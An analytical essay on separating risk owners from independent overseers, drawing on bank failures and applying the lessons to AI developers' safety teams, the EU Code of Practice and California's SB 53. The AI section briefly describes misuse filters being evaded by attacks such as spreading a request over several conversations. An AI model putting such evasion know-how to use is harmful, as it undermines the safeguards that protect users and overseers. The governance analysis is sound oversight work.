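| Community Bank managers and their risk officer | In 2002, that staff were manipulating the sales system; by late 2013, that dismissals were running at about 1,000 a year | Added training and monitoring; lowered sales goals slightly for 2013; kept dismissal numbers from the board |
| Central risk function | The head of operational risk knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year before she left around the end of 2013; Loughlin was worried about sales pressure in 2012 and heard the figure in April 2014 | Raised the issue with the board in early 2014; lowered its risk rating from high to medium a year later; set up a dedicated oversight unit in late 2015 |
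| Investigators, lawyers and human resources | An investigator's report in August 2004 linked cheating to fear of dismissal and suggested reducing or ending sales goals | Mostly handled cases one by one; the directors found no sign that anyone took the report further up |
| Internal audit | The chief auditor of the time received the 2004 report; senior auditors received a warning of "a spike" in serious cases in July 2012 | Rated the controls for detecting violations effective in December 2013; did not look for root causes |
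| Board of directors | Heard in February 2014 that sales practices were a "noteworthy risk" | Asked for total dismissals in May 2015 but received a figure of only 230; learned the true total in September 2016 |

Many people knew a good deal about the problem, but the division of labour gave each of them a reason to leave it to someone else. The head of operational risk thought that sales practices were the responsibility of the businesses, the lawyers, human resources, the auditors and the investigators. The auditors judged the bonus plans from documents, without interviewing any bankers, because they felt that the first and second lines should examine how the plans worked in practice. They also didn't follow up the July 2012 warning. One recipient assumed that the sender, the head of corporate security, was already doing so. Sagan saw the same danger in adding guards to a nuclear site, since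 each guard may rely on the others.

The auditors also saw the dismissals as evidence that the bank's controls were working, since it was finding and firing people who broke the rules. That would have been a fair test of a system for catching occasional cheats, but it could not show why there were so many. Chief executive John Stumpf made a similar mistake when he heard that the Community Bank was dismissing 1% of its staff each year and concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly.

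The report's obvious weakness is that the directors were investigating a company they governed. The governance adviser Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they had largely ignored the board's own role. They did admit three failings, including being too slow to bring risk staff under central control. Tolstedt and the head of corporate security declined to be interviewed, so the account of Tolstedt's motives comes from other people. The findings about the auditors are firmer, because they rest partly on what the auditors said about themselves.

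The blurring at Wells Fargo was therefore different from CBA's. Nobody doubted that Tolstedt ran the business, but several groups each believed that another was watching her. Russ Anderson had also lost her independence and habitually defended the business to outsiders.

### Making overseers answer for their oversight

Wells Fargo's board imposed the largest pay penalties on the people who ran the business. Tolstedt and Stumpf together lost about $135 million in forfeited and reclaimed pay. The heads of risk, law, human resources and audit were among eight executives who lost a combined $32 million.

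The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, then tried to penalise some of the overseers personally. In January 2020 it brought charges against Russ Anderson, former chief auditor David Julian, and Paul McLinko, a senior member of Julian's team. Five years later, the OCC (2025) ruled that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay, and banned her from the industry. According to Banking Dive, Julian had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and had failed to report it adequately to those above him.

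Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges Against Five Former Senior Wells Fargo Bank* lists the penalties the OCC first sought. The penalties in its final decisions were far larger, but the OCC gave up almost all of that money within the year. In April the OCC (2025) settled with the two auditors. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the OCC later dropped Russ Anderson's fine entirely.

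| | Sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $5 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The auditors also accepted orders governing their future conduct. But their settlement ended their appeal, so no court decided whether the OCC had set the right standard for them. After more than five years of litigation, the three overseers paid a total of $150,000 in fines. Poor oversight is probably harder to punish than poor management, since the fault is usually a failure to ask a question. A company that wants its overseers held accountable can't count on a regulator to do it.

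### The argument over a "1.5 line"

Every large bank employs people who design controls, test them and record failures, but don't sell or lend. Many banks now put some of these people inside the business, in what practitioners call a "1.5" or "1B" line. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among the banks that have revised their frameworks. Some banks have added intermediate lines, and others now sort staff by what they do instead of by department.

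The argument for placing control staff in the business is that the business then has less reason to rely on the risk function. Those staff are close to the work and can fix a weak process before it causes harm. Turner quotes a related opinion that misconduct stems mainly from the business model and culture, and so belongs firmly in the first line. CBA moved people from its risk team into the retail business for similar reasons.

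Banks told Risk.net that putting risk controllers in the first line had been costly and had left it top-heavy. This arrangement can also recreate the original problem, because a lending manager can treat risk as the job of the control officer at the next desk just as easily as the job of another department.

Another danger is that the central risk function may rely on the business it oversees for information, as it did at Wells Fargo. The bank's directors describe Russ Anderson as the leader of the first line's risk work, yet Loughlin relied on her to tell him what was happening in the branches. Wells Fargo's remedy was the reverse of CBA's. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central function, and it planned to move another 1,100 in 2017.

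The two banks had different problems, which is why these remedies look contradictory. At CBA the risk owners did too little of the risk management themselves, and at Wells Fargo the overseers couldn't see enough of the business. Control staff inside the business can help with the first problem, provided everyone treats them as part of the first line and the risk function has its own sources of information. Laker and colleagues accept that no single version of the three lines is best, but they insist that business managers must keep responsibility for risk and that the roles of the first two lines must stay clearly separate.

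### Defining the owner by what a unit does

In September 2014 the OCC issued "heightened standards" for the largest banks it supervises. The standards define the first line by what a unit does, whatever its name. A unit that is accountable for a risk belongs to the first line if it works to bring in revenue or cut costs, helps deliver products to customers, or provides technology to the rest of the bank. A technology department therefore isn't exempt from owning the risks of its systems just because it doesn't sell anything.

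The OCC had observed that people find it hard to feel they own a risk when several units are responsible for it. In a passage that Laker and colleagues quote, the OCC added that banks whose business leaders considered themselves accountable for the risks they created had fared better in the 2008 crisis. A supervisor is well placed to notice this pattern, but leaders who accept responsibility may also be more careful in other ways, so it doesn't show that a new definition would make a careless bank safer.

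Wells Fargo was large enough for the standards to apply. Its Community Bank dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014, 960 in 2015 and 483 in the first five months of 2016. The decline had more obvious causes than the standards. Newspaper articles in late 2013 had drawn attention to the problem, and the bank had begun to ease its sales goals. The definition could not have helped much, because Wells Fargo already knew which unit was its first line.

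### Naming the person who answers

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted to make individuals answerable as well as departments. It proposed that banks assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or leaving the decision to a committee. Managers could then no longer use the Orient Express defence. If regulators had successfully taken action against a bank over a failure, the responsible managers would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it, or face action themselves. The commission also wanted to make reckless management a crime.

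The regime that UK banks have followed since March 2016 grew out of these proposals, but Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof, so the regulator must show that a manager fell short. Australia introduced a similar scheme for its large banks in July 2018, which required each bank to keep "accountability maps" recording who answered for its key risks.

CBA's history suggests that writing the principle down achieves little. Its board already had a policy under which managers could delegate responsibility but not accountability, and could be dismissed for exceeding their authority. The inquiry found that practice fell far short of this policy.

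Naming a particular person for a particular task seems to help more. In 2006 CBA introduced a system for recording the collateral behind its loans, which both lenders and risk staff used. In December 2014 internal auditors reported that the system had never had an owner in the business and that the bank couldn't rely on it as a single, accurate record. The bank spent part of 2015 preparing a case for an upgrade while its managers disagreed about who owned the system. The disagreement lasted until the chief executive, who had the authority to settle it, made two executives jointly accountable. The bank carried out the upgrade over 2016 and early 2017. APRA and the auditors were also pressing for action, so the appointments may not have been the only reason it went ahead.

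CBA's subsidiary in New Zealand went further and tied pay to risk ownership. After one risk failure, the general manager who answered for the outcome lost their entire bonus. The subsidiary also adjusted the pay of people who could have spotted the problem earlier, of its chief executive and finance chief, and of its chief risk officer, who answered for the oversight.

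## How did bank risk functions lose their independence?

A bank can settle who owns each risk and still have overseers who let almost everything through. One reason is *capture*, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests or adopt the views of the people under review. Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Wells Fargo's branches, is a likely example. Other risk managers keep their own judgement but lack the information, knowledge or rank to influence decisions. The two problems look the same from outside because the deal goes ahead in both cases. They need different remedies, because giving a captured risk manager more power only helps the business get what it wants.

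### Six routes

Bank risk functions lost their independence most obviously through their reporting lines. Most report to the board on paper, but as Arndorfer and Minto point out in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (2015), their staff deal mainly with senior management from day to day. Staff who work that closely with the business may adopt its views over time. Zhivitskaya adds that every line of defence ultimately answers to the chief executive, even if it also reports to board committees. The chair of one risk committee told her that risk functions often weren't separate from the business "far enough up".

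Risk functions can also lose their independence through pay. At an insurer that Zhivitskaya observed, the bonuses of business and risk staff depended partly on their own performance and partly on the company's results, often half and half. Internal auditors' bonuses depended only on their own performance, so that they wouldn't lose money by uncovering something that hurt the results. A new chief risk officer put the risk staff on the same terms as the auditors. One senior employee thought this was a mistake. In his view, risk managers exist to help the company earn a better return for the risk it takes, so they should share in that return.

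He had a point, because a bonus tied to the whole company's profits gives a risk manager little reason to favour any one deal. But annual profits can look excellent for years while the risk of a rare disaster builds up. The new terms also had a weakness, because if a bonus depends entirely on personal performance, whoever judges that performance controls the bonus. A risk manager appraised by the head of the business would be worse off than before. Arndorfer and Minto note that jobs in the business are still better paid and more senior than jobs in risk, so an able risk manager may also not want to offend a possible future employer.

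Risk functions also depend on the business for information, and boards depend on both. Zhivitskaya describes an investment bank that lost heavily on American mortgage securities. Its board had seen the bank's exposure after subtracting hedges, which are positions meant to gain when others lose. The hedges protected the bank only against modest price falls, so the board needed the figure before hedging, which it hadn't seen separately. This could happen without anyone lying. In the two firms where Zhivitskaya was an observer, more than half of the management information that reached the risk committee was a filtered version of what lower committees had already received.

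Good information can be useless to people who lack the expertise to interpret it. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year before the bank discovered them in 2008. According to Arndorfer and Minto, the back office and risk control departments opened several inquiries into irregularities in his trades. But they didn't understand what the irregularities meant, and nobody challenged Kerviel's false explanations hard enough.

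Lim, Woods and colleagues (2017) found in *The paradoxes of risk management in the banking sector* that rules meant to make risk functions structurally independent had not corrected the imbalance of power. Trading and investment staff still dominated the people who were supposed to control them. Woods, Linsley and Maffei (2016), summarizing the same research in *Accounting and Risk Special Issue*, explain that the two sides had different goals, identities and levels of knowledge. Regulation passed the conflict between them down to individuals instead of removing it. A risk officer whose bank wants both growth and caution has to work out what balance it wants on each deal.

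Finally, a bank's risk function can lose its independence when the post of chief risk officer is empty. Even though nobody has captured the job, the bank has no one of that rank to object.

### Partner or police?

Several of these routes begin with a useful arrangement. A risk manager who sits beside the traders learns what they are doing and can influence a deal before anyone commits to it, but the traders also become her colleagues. Zhivitskaya describes the choice using three styles identified by the risk specialist Paul Sweeting. In the first, the business pursues profit, the risk function tries to minimise risk, and they fight. In the second, the risk function writes policies and enforces them. In the third, the two sides work as partners to earn as much as they can within an agreed level of risk.

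The insurer's risk function acted more like police. Its head of model oversight compared the work to marking homework, because his team told the business where to improve and then decided whether to insist on seeing corrections. The investment bank that Zhivitskaya observed in 2012 wanted a partnership between risk managers and traders. It put some risk managers on the trading floors and kept others in a central function. The central staff were supposed to spend time with the traders every week, but most of those she interviewed said they couldn't always find the time. Their distance from the traders was therefore partly accidental, and they lost some of the knowledge the visits were meant to give them.

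Chief risk officers disagree about what partnership means. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, some wanted the risk function to give influential expert advice on major decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. Measures that affect people's pay give the risk function influence even when managers don't want its advice. However, they also give the business more reason to dispute or manipulate the measures.

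Zhivitskaya studied how people understood their work, not how much money their firms lost, so she can't show which style is safer. Policing also has drawbacks, as the inflated ratings at the Swiss banks Brown and colleagues studied showed. A reasonable compromise is to let risk managers work closely with the business while someone else decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. In each of the following cases, people inside the bank saw the warning signs and did too little about them, which suggests that working closely with the business does little good if risk managers lack power.

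### JPMorgan: risk managers who answered to the unit's head

The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its London traders built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies can repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one member of the team the "London Whale". The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents.

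For several years the unit's most senior risk manager, Peter Weiland, reported to Ina Drew, the head of the unit, and had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk function. Wells Fargo's branches had the same arrangement. Drew's unit got its first designated chief risk officer only in January 2012, after the trouble had begun, and the appointee had little experience of managing risk.

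That month the unit exceeded its limit on *value at risk*, an estimate of the most a portfolio would probably lose in a day. Its positions also helped push the bank over its own limit. The bank's chief executive approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, and at the end of the month the unit switched to a new value-at-risk model. The unit's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. A specialist working for the unit had designed the model, which relied on staff copying data into spreadsheets by hand. The bank withdrew the model in May.

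Between January and April the unit breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. In February another measure of risk projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed the number as "garbage". The eventual loss almost exactly matched it, but this was partly luck, because the measure estimated what the portfolio might lose over a year in extreme conditions rather than forecasting its actual loss. A sensible risk manager could have doubted the number, but he would have needed to find out why it was so high before the traders went on buying.

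The breaches were therefore visible, but the people who saw them tended to question the measurements before the trades. The reporting line explains a good part of this, since Weiland's boss, Drew, was also responsible for the unit's profits. It can't explain all of it, because neither the central team that approved the new model nor the senior executives who accepted a higher limit worked for Drew. Moving Weiland into the central risk function might have made it easier for him to object, but he would still have needed someone there to back him.

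### Credit Suisse: a salesman in charge of a client's risk

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, made large bets on a few companies' shares through *swaps* with several banks. Under a swap, the bank pays the client if the shares rise, and the client pays the bank if they fall. The client hands over collateral, called margin, in case it can't pay. Archegos defaulted in March 2021, and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Four of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul Weiss to investigate. The investigation led to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which drew on more than 80 interviews.

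In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to reduce the margin on Archegos's swaps to about 7.5% of their value. If the shares fell by 20% before the bank could sell them, the margin would cover less than half the loss. The following year, the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted rose to more than ten times the $20 million limit. Staff in both the business and the credit risk function discussed the breach but let it continue for months.

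Credit Suisse's planned remedy was dynamic margining, which would require more collateral as a client's portfolio became riskier. The bank sent Archegos a proposal in February 2021 and got no answer. In March an analyst arranged three calls to discuss it, and Archegos cancelled them all. During the same weeks, Bloomberg reported, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos.

Risk staff inside the business, a version of the "1.5 line", had the main responsibility for setting these terms. After the team's longstanding head died, the bank replaced him with a man who had worked in sales, had looked after the Archegos relationship and had little background in risk management. His new job in effect required him to demand more money from a client he had spent years keeping happy. The appointment can explain the team's loss of independence without a corrupt motive, and the investigators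 found no evidence of fraud.

Lower-ranking staff saw the breaches, but top executives told the investigators that they hadn't known how large the exposure was until the week of the default. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* casts some doubt on this excuse. American rules required the board or chief executive of the units that traded the swaps to review quarterly reports on the units' risk exposure. The bank's finance chief was also chief executive of those units and sat on the committee that was supposed to pass on important risk information. The investigators did not discuss these duties, a notable gap in an inquiry that the bank itself had commissioned.

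Unclear ownership also contributed. According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*, two co-heads each believed the other ran the business. Even a tougher risk officer would have had trouble working out whom to object to. The bank later punished 23 people and removed nine executives.

### Silicon Valley Bank: an empty post and a convenient assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors panicked in March 2023, and the bank, which had once held more than $200 billion in assets, collapsed within days. The collapse cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

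Silicon Valley Bank had no working chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year interest rates rose. According to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left the bank in October. Her successor started in December and worked in New York, across the country from most of the bank's leaders.

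That same April, the bank changed an assumption in the model it used to estimate how rising interest rates would affect its long-term value. In such a model, a bank loses on its bonds when rates rise but gains on deposits that keep paying the old, low rate. The longer it expects depositors to stay, the larger the gain. Suppose a rise of two percentage points would cost a bank $10 billion on its bonds, and it has $100 billion of deposits. If it assumes depositors will stay for two years, its estimated saving is about $4 billion and its net loss is $6 billion. If it assumes four years, the saving rises to about $8 billion and the net loss falls to $2 billion, although the bank owns the same bonds.

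When Silicon Valley Bank breached its risk limit, it changed its model to assume that depositors would stay longer, which brought its measured risk back within the limit. This was a strange assumption to adopt while interest rates were rising, because higher rates give depositors a reason to move their money. A Federal Reserve review led by its vice chair Michael Barr (Federal Reserve, 2023) concluded that the bank's board and management had failed to manage its risks, and criticised the bank for changing the model instead of reducing the risk.

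The bank had breached its long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017, when it did have a chief risk officer, and it had bought most of the bonds before she stepped down. The vacancy can't explain those earlier decisions, but it may explain why nobody with enough authority resisted the new assumption or pressed the bank to protect itself while rates were rising. As at JPMorgan, the people responsible had seen the breach and made it disappear from the figures.

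### What a list of failures leaves out

Investigators study banks that have lost money. If a risk manager talks a trader out of a ruinous position, the bank has no loss to explain and nobody publishes a report. Case reports therefore can't show how often risk managers succeed, or whether the successful ones have different reporting lines.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 banks let the head of a business supervise its risk managers. Investigators would then find that arrangement at about nine in ten of the banks that had disasters, even if it did no harm. To tell whether it contributed, they would also need to know how common it was among banks that avoided disaster. Similarly, a reader can't judge whether more than 330 limit breaches in four months are a sign of poor risk management without knowing how many a well-run trading unit would have and how it would respond to them.

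Hindsight adds to the problem. An investigator who knows that a portfolio lost $6.2 billion will notice the email that predicted a loss of $6.3 billion, and may pay less attention to the false alarms that the same staff rightly ignored in earlier years.

Archegos partly avoids this problem, because several banks dealt with the same client and faced the same default. Bloomberg reports that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Its handling of the client must explain some of the difference. But the other banks may have held more collateral or sold their shares sooner, and neither would prove that their risk managers were more independent. The cases are good evidence of how a check can fail, but the loan records in Berg's study are better evidence of how much a working check helps.

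### Matching the remedy to the route

Each route calls for a somewhat different repair, and each repair leaves something undone.

| Route | Possible remedy | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting line | Give the chief risk officer direct access to the board | The board still relies on management for most of its information |
| Pay and career | Have the central risk function or the board decide pay, promotion and dismissal | Jobs in the business may still pay better |
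| Dependence for information | Give risk staff their own access to trading and exposure data | Someone has to understand the data |
| Lack of expertise | Pay enough to recruit experienced people from the business | Recruits may bring old loyalties with them |
| Low standing | Require senior managers to resolve a breach by a fixed date | They can raise the limit or change the model |
| Empty post | Name a deputy with full powers in advance | A weak deputy fills the post without doing the job |

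Direct access to the board is the most popular of these remedies. It helps a risk officer whose boss is suppressing bad news, as long as she is willing to use it. At JPMorgan, it might have given Weiland a way around Drew. It would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, where the Federal Reserve counted the board among the causes of the failure. Zhivitskaya found that non-executive directors, who sit on the board without running the company, are part-time and often not experts in risk. They also have no equivalent of the external auditor to verify what they learn about risk. Some of those she interviewed tried to compensate by talking to regulators, auditors and staff below the top level, but they had no consistent method.

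Control over hiring, pay and dismissal matters more than a reporting line, because a risk manager who can report to the board can still lose her bonus for doing so. At the investment bank where Zhivitskaya observed risk staff in 2012, management had to consult the board's risk committee about the chief risk officer's pay, but this protects only the chief risk officer. Most challenges come from people several levels below, such as the analyst whose calls Archegos kept cancelling, and a board can't appraise hundreds of them. The central risk function would have to do that, including for risk staff who work alongside the business.

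One objection to this is that a central manager who rarely visits the trading floor may not know which of her staff ask good questions, and could reward those who raise the most objections. A risk manager who gains from saying no isn't exercising independent judgement either. It is fair to ask the people she oversees whether she understands their work, provided they don't decide what happens to her.

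Banks could also borrow from the rules for external auditors. Arndorfer and Minto note that many countries now limit how long an audit firm can serve the same client, because auditors lose objectivity as they grow close to a client. Rotating risk managers between businesses would counter the same tendency, though some expertise would be lost with each move. Credit Suisse could have applied a simpler rule and barred anyone from overseeing a client whose relationship they had recently managed.

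The main lesson of Lim and colleagues' research is that none of these changes removes the power of people who bring in revenue. *The three lines of defence* similarly argues that managing risk well matters more than the organisation chart. Reporting lines still determine who can fire whom, though, which mattered at JPMorgan.

### A fourth line outside the bank

If everyone inside a bank depends on it for a living, one answer is to rely more on people outside. Arndorfer and Minto propose treating external auditors and bank supervisors, who already examine banks, as a *fourth line of defence*. They would regularly share information with each other and with internal audit, discuss what to examine, and compare methods and findings. Supervisors could demand any information that the auditors held. This would combine the internal auditor's closer knowledge of the bank, the external auditor's experience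 of its competitors, and the supervisor's power to order changes.

The three groups could have cooperated much more. Arndorfer and Minto cite a survey in which 70% of supervisors had access to audit information but only 50% reviewed it as part of their regular inspections. They also acknowledge that the audit material itself had a weakness, because audit regulators who inspected external audits of the largest financial institutions found deficiencies in the testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits they examined. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had done too little to know whether the bank's accounts were wrong.

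Closer contact also brings risks. Arndorfer and Minto warn that sharing more information may change people's behaviour for the worse, and that one bank's confidential information could reach another. A supervisor who works with internal auditors as collaborators must also judge how good their work is, and the same conflict between partnership and policing exists inside banks. The proposed solution is to give the two jobs to different supervisory staff.

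The proposal also does little to help the risk function directly. It strengthens the link between internal audit and outsiders, who usually examine a risk after the business has taken it. A better meeting next quarter doesn't help a risk manager who is losing an argument about a trade today, unless she can take the argument to the supervisor herself.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had the legal power to intervene, and their pay did not depend on the bank's profits. But they spent too long gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves before using that power. The Federal Reserve admitted that they had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

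## Which line does an AI safety team belong to?

An AI safety team often does the work of both risk owners and risk overseers, so it may not fit into one line. A company can put both kinds of work in one department, but it can't then count that department's approval as an independent check.

### Sorting the work by activity

Six common kinds of safety work each include tasks for the risk owner and tasks for an overseer. One is building *misuse filters*, software that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous.

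| Activity | Owning the risk | Overseeing the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model to behave | Choosing the training data and methods; running the training | Setting the standard of behaviour; checking whether the model meets it |
| Building misuse filters | Designing the filter, choosing how strict it is and keeping it working | Setting what it must block; trying to get past it |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Running tests to find and fix problems | Setting how hard testers must try; repeating the most important tests |
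| Writing the risk assessment | Explaining what could go wrong and why the remaining risk is tolerable | Disputing that explanation or preparing a separate one |
| Judging whether safeguards suffice | Deciding to proceed with the remaining risk | Deciding whether the safeguards meet a standard set in advance |
| Handling incidents | Stopping the harm and repairing the safeguard | Finding out why it failed and whether the earlier assessment was wrong |

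Judging whether safeguards are good enough involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a filter must block 95% of test requests for help making a pathogen, and a reviewer finds that it blocks 96%. She can report that the filter meets the standard. But four in every hundred requests still get through, and someone has to decide whether the release is worth that risk. If she decides this too, she has accepted the risk, as the risk managers did at the bank in Berg's study.

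People disagree most about who should write the risk assessment. Schuett leaves it mainly to the owners, with help from the overseers. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, gives the job of conducting risk assessments to an executive on the overseeing side.

If the product team writes the assessment, the reviewers depend on what that team tells them, as Swiss credit officers did when they read loan officers' inflated opinions. If the safety team writes it, the product team may stop thinking of the risk as its own, as happened at Commonwealth Bank, and the safety team can no longer review the assessment independently. It seems better for the person leading the release to write and sign the case for it, and for the overseers to test the most important claims in that case themselves.

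Incidents can also turn a safety team that oversees risk into one that owns it. When users find a way around a filter, someone has to fix the filter quickly, and the safety team may be the only people who know how. If they later judge whether the fix was good enough, they are reviewing their own work.

### When one team builds a safeguard and judges it

Reviewing one's own work causes problems even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team builds a misuse filter and tests it with 1,000 attacks, all of kinds it had in mind while building. The filter stops 970. An outside tester then tries methods the team never considered, such as spreading a request over several conversations, and the filter stops only 60% of those attacks. If one in five real attacks uses an unforeseen method, just over 10% of real attacks get through, but the team would report 3% based on its own test.

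More tests by the same team would not help much, because the team would keep drawing on the same idea of what an attack looks like. It also has a reason to judge its own work leniently, since finding the filter inadequate would delay the release.

Builders should still test their own safeguards, because they know where the weak points are likely to be and can fix them quickly. But the company needs somebody else to attack the safeguards before it relies on the test results.

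A separate decision-maker solves only part of this problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how developers use new models inside their own companies, proposes that a team evaluate the model, apply safeguards and write a report, and that a separate oversight board decide whether staff may use the model. The board has the advantage of having no safeguards of its own to defend. However, its evidence comes from the team that applied the safeguards, so it could make an independent decision based on that team's review of its own work. The board would need some evidence from people outside that team.

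### Schuett's proposal

Schuett treats research and product leads as the risk owners and advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for the risks between several executives, because this can dilute it. In Schuett's model, the second line consists mainly of a risk management team and a legal and compliance team, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process.

Schuett's sample organisation chart puts the head of alignment among the risk owners. That person leads research on making models do what people intend, so the placement makes sense if the research shapes the models the company builds. Schuett also considers whether technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could do second line work, and concludes that companies "should arguably avoid assigning second line responsibilities to them". The sentence appears in both the 2022 preprint and the version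 that *AI & Society* accepted in October 2023.

The only reason Schuett gives nearby is that these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. This reason is weak because a company can change how people see their job by changing their duties. Schuett himself suggests workshops to make such teams aware of their wider responsibility. The observation may also be out of date. The published version adds that OpenAI's new Preparedness team was a notable exception among medium-sized labs, which usually had no dedicated risk management team.

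In the published version, Schuett also adds knowing how to evaluate dangerous capabilities as an example of the expertise that the second line should provide. This makes the advice harder to follow, because the people who know how to do this are likely to be on the technical safety team. A second line made up of lawyers and general risk managers might resemble the control staff at Société Générale, who looked into Kerviel's trades several times without understanding what they had found.

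The danger of self-review is a better reason for Schuett's advice, but it supports a narrower rule, that people should not oversee work they do or have recently done. A company could follow this rule and still move a safety researcher into the risk function. Schuett's proposal allows such moves, since he expected companies to train either AI experts in risk management or risk managers in AI.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites Schuett's paper but lists the technical safety and security teams among those the second line can include. It also suggests that the second line report to the board or its risk committee, while the research team reports to the chief executive. This would give the second line technical expertise and let it raise concerns without going through management. But if the technical safety team also trains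 the models or builds the filters, it would be overseeing its own work.

Schuett uses a different test for lawyers. He places a legal team in the first line if it is actually responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it has no decision power and only gives support. By this test, any safety team that could block a release would own the risk. The IIA's position, that overseers can set limits without owning the risk, is more useful here. A veto does make a team more like an owner, as it did at Berg's bank, but a team that cannot hold up a release can only advise.

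### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. Measure 8.1 of the chapter requires signatories to define four responsibilities and allocate them across the company, from the board to operational teams.

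Readers who know the three lines model may misread the names of these responsibilities. In the Code, "systemic risk oversight" is the board's job, and the work that banks give to the second line is called "support and monitoring".

| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it under the suggested arrangement | Nearest equivalent in a bank | Exception for small firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic risk oversight: overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Board | One board member may hold it |
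| Systemic risk ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them | First line | None |
| Support and monitoring: helping with and checking risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not also run research or product development | Second line | One executive, with no stated bar on other duties |
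| Systemic risk assurance: telling the board whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive, a board subcommittee or similar, with support from internal audit and, as appropriate, outsiders | Third line | The board reviews the process itself from time to time |

The Code separates ownership from oversight most clearly in its rule about the supporting executive, who must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A company therefore couldn't make its head of research its chief risk officer under this arrangement. A small firm apparently could, because the exception requires only that some executive do the supporting and monitoring. This is reasonable for a company with very few executives, although a small company's model isn't necessarily less dangerous.

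Even for large companies, the separation is optional in two ways. First, a developer can decline to sign the Code and show its compliance with the AI Act in another way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. An advantage of signing is that regulators will assume a company following the Code also complies with the Act. Second, a signatory can allocate the four responsibilities differently from the arrangement in the table, which is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1, if it can show that this suits its structure.

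The rule also leaves room for self-review. It restricts what an executive may run, but Measure 8.1 doesn't similarly restrict the staff below. Building a misuse filter reduces risk, so it may not count as an activity that produces systemic risk. If it doesn't, one executive could supervise both the people who build the filter and the people who judge it without breaking the rule.

The Code also doesn't settle who accepts the remaining risk. Its glossary defines "systemic risk assessment" to include deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Read literally alongside Measure 8.1, this could mean that the supporting executive makes that decision as part of "conducting risk assessments". The drafters may not have intended this, because they also made the owners responsible for managing the assessment process. A company that adopts the arrangement should write down who makes the final decision, or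 it could end up with the same confusion as Commonwealth Bank.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and top executives to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information and computing power matter especially for oversight, because a reviewer who can't see the test records or rerun the tests has to take the product team's word for the results. But the measure sets no minimum and requires only that resources be appropriate to the risks. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, mentions giving staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives, but only as an example of what a healthy culture might include.

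### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main requirements to developers of the largest AI models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer only has to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation". It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who should do the review, so a company could apparently comply by having its head of research review their own safeguards.

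SB 53 could make it harder for a developer to abandon a separation between risk owners and overseers. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If the framework gives a separate team the job of reviewing safeguards, the company can't quietly skip the review. But this rewards vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has less to comply with.

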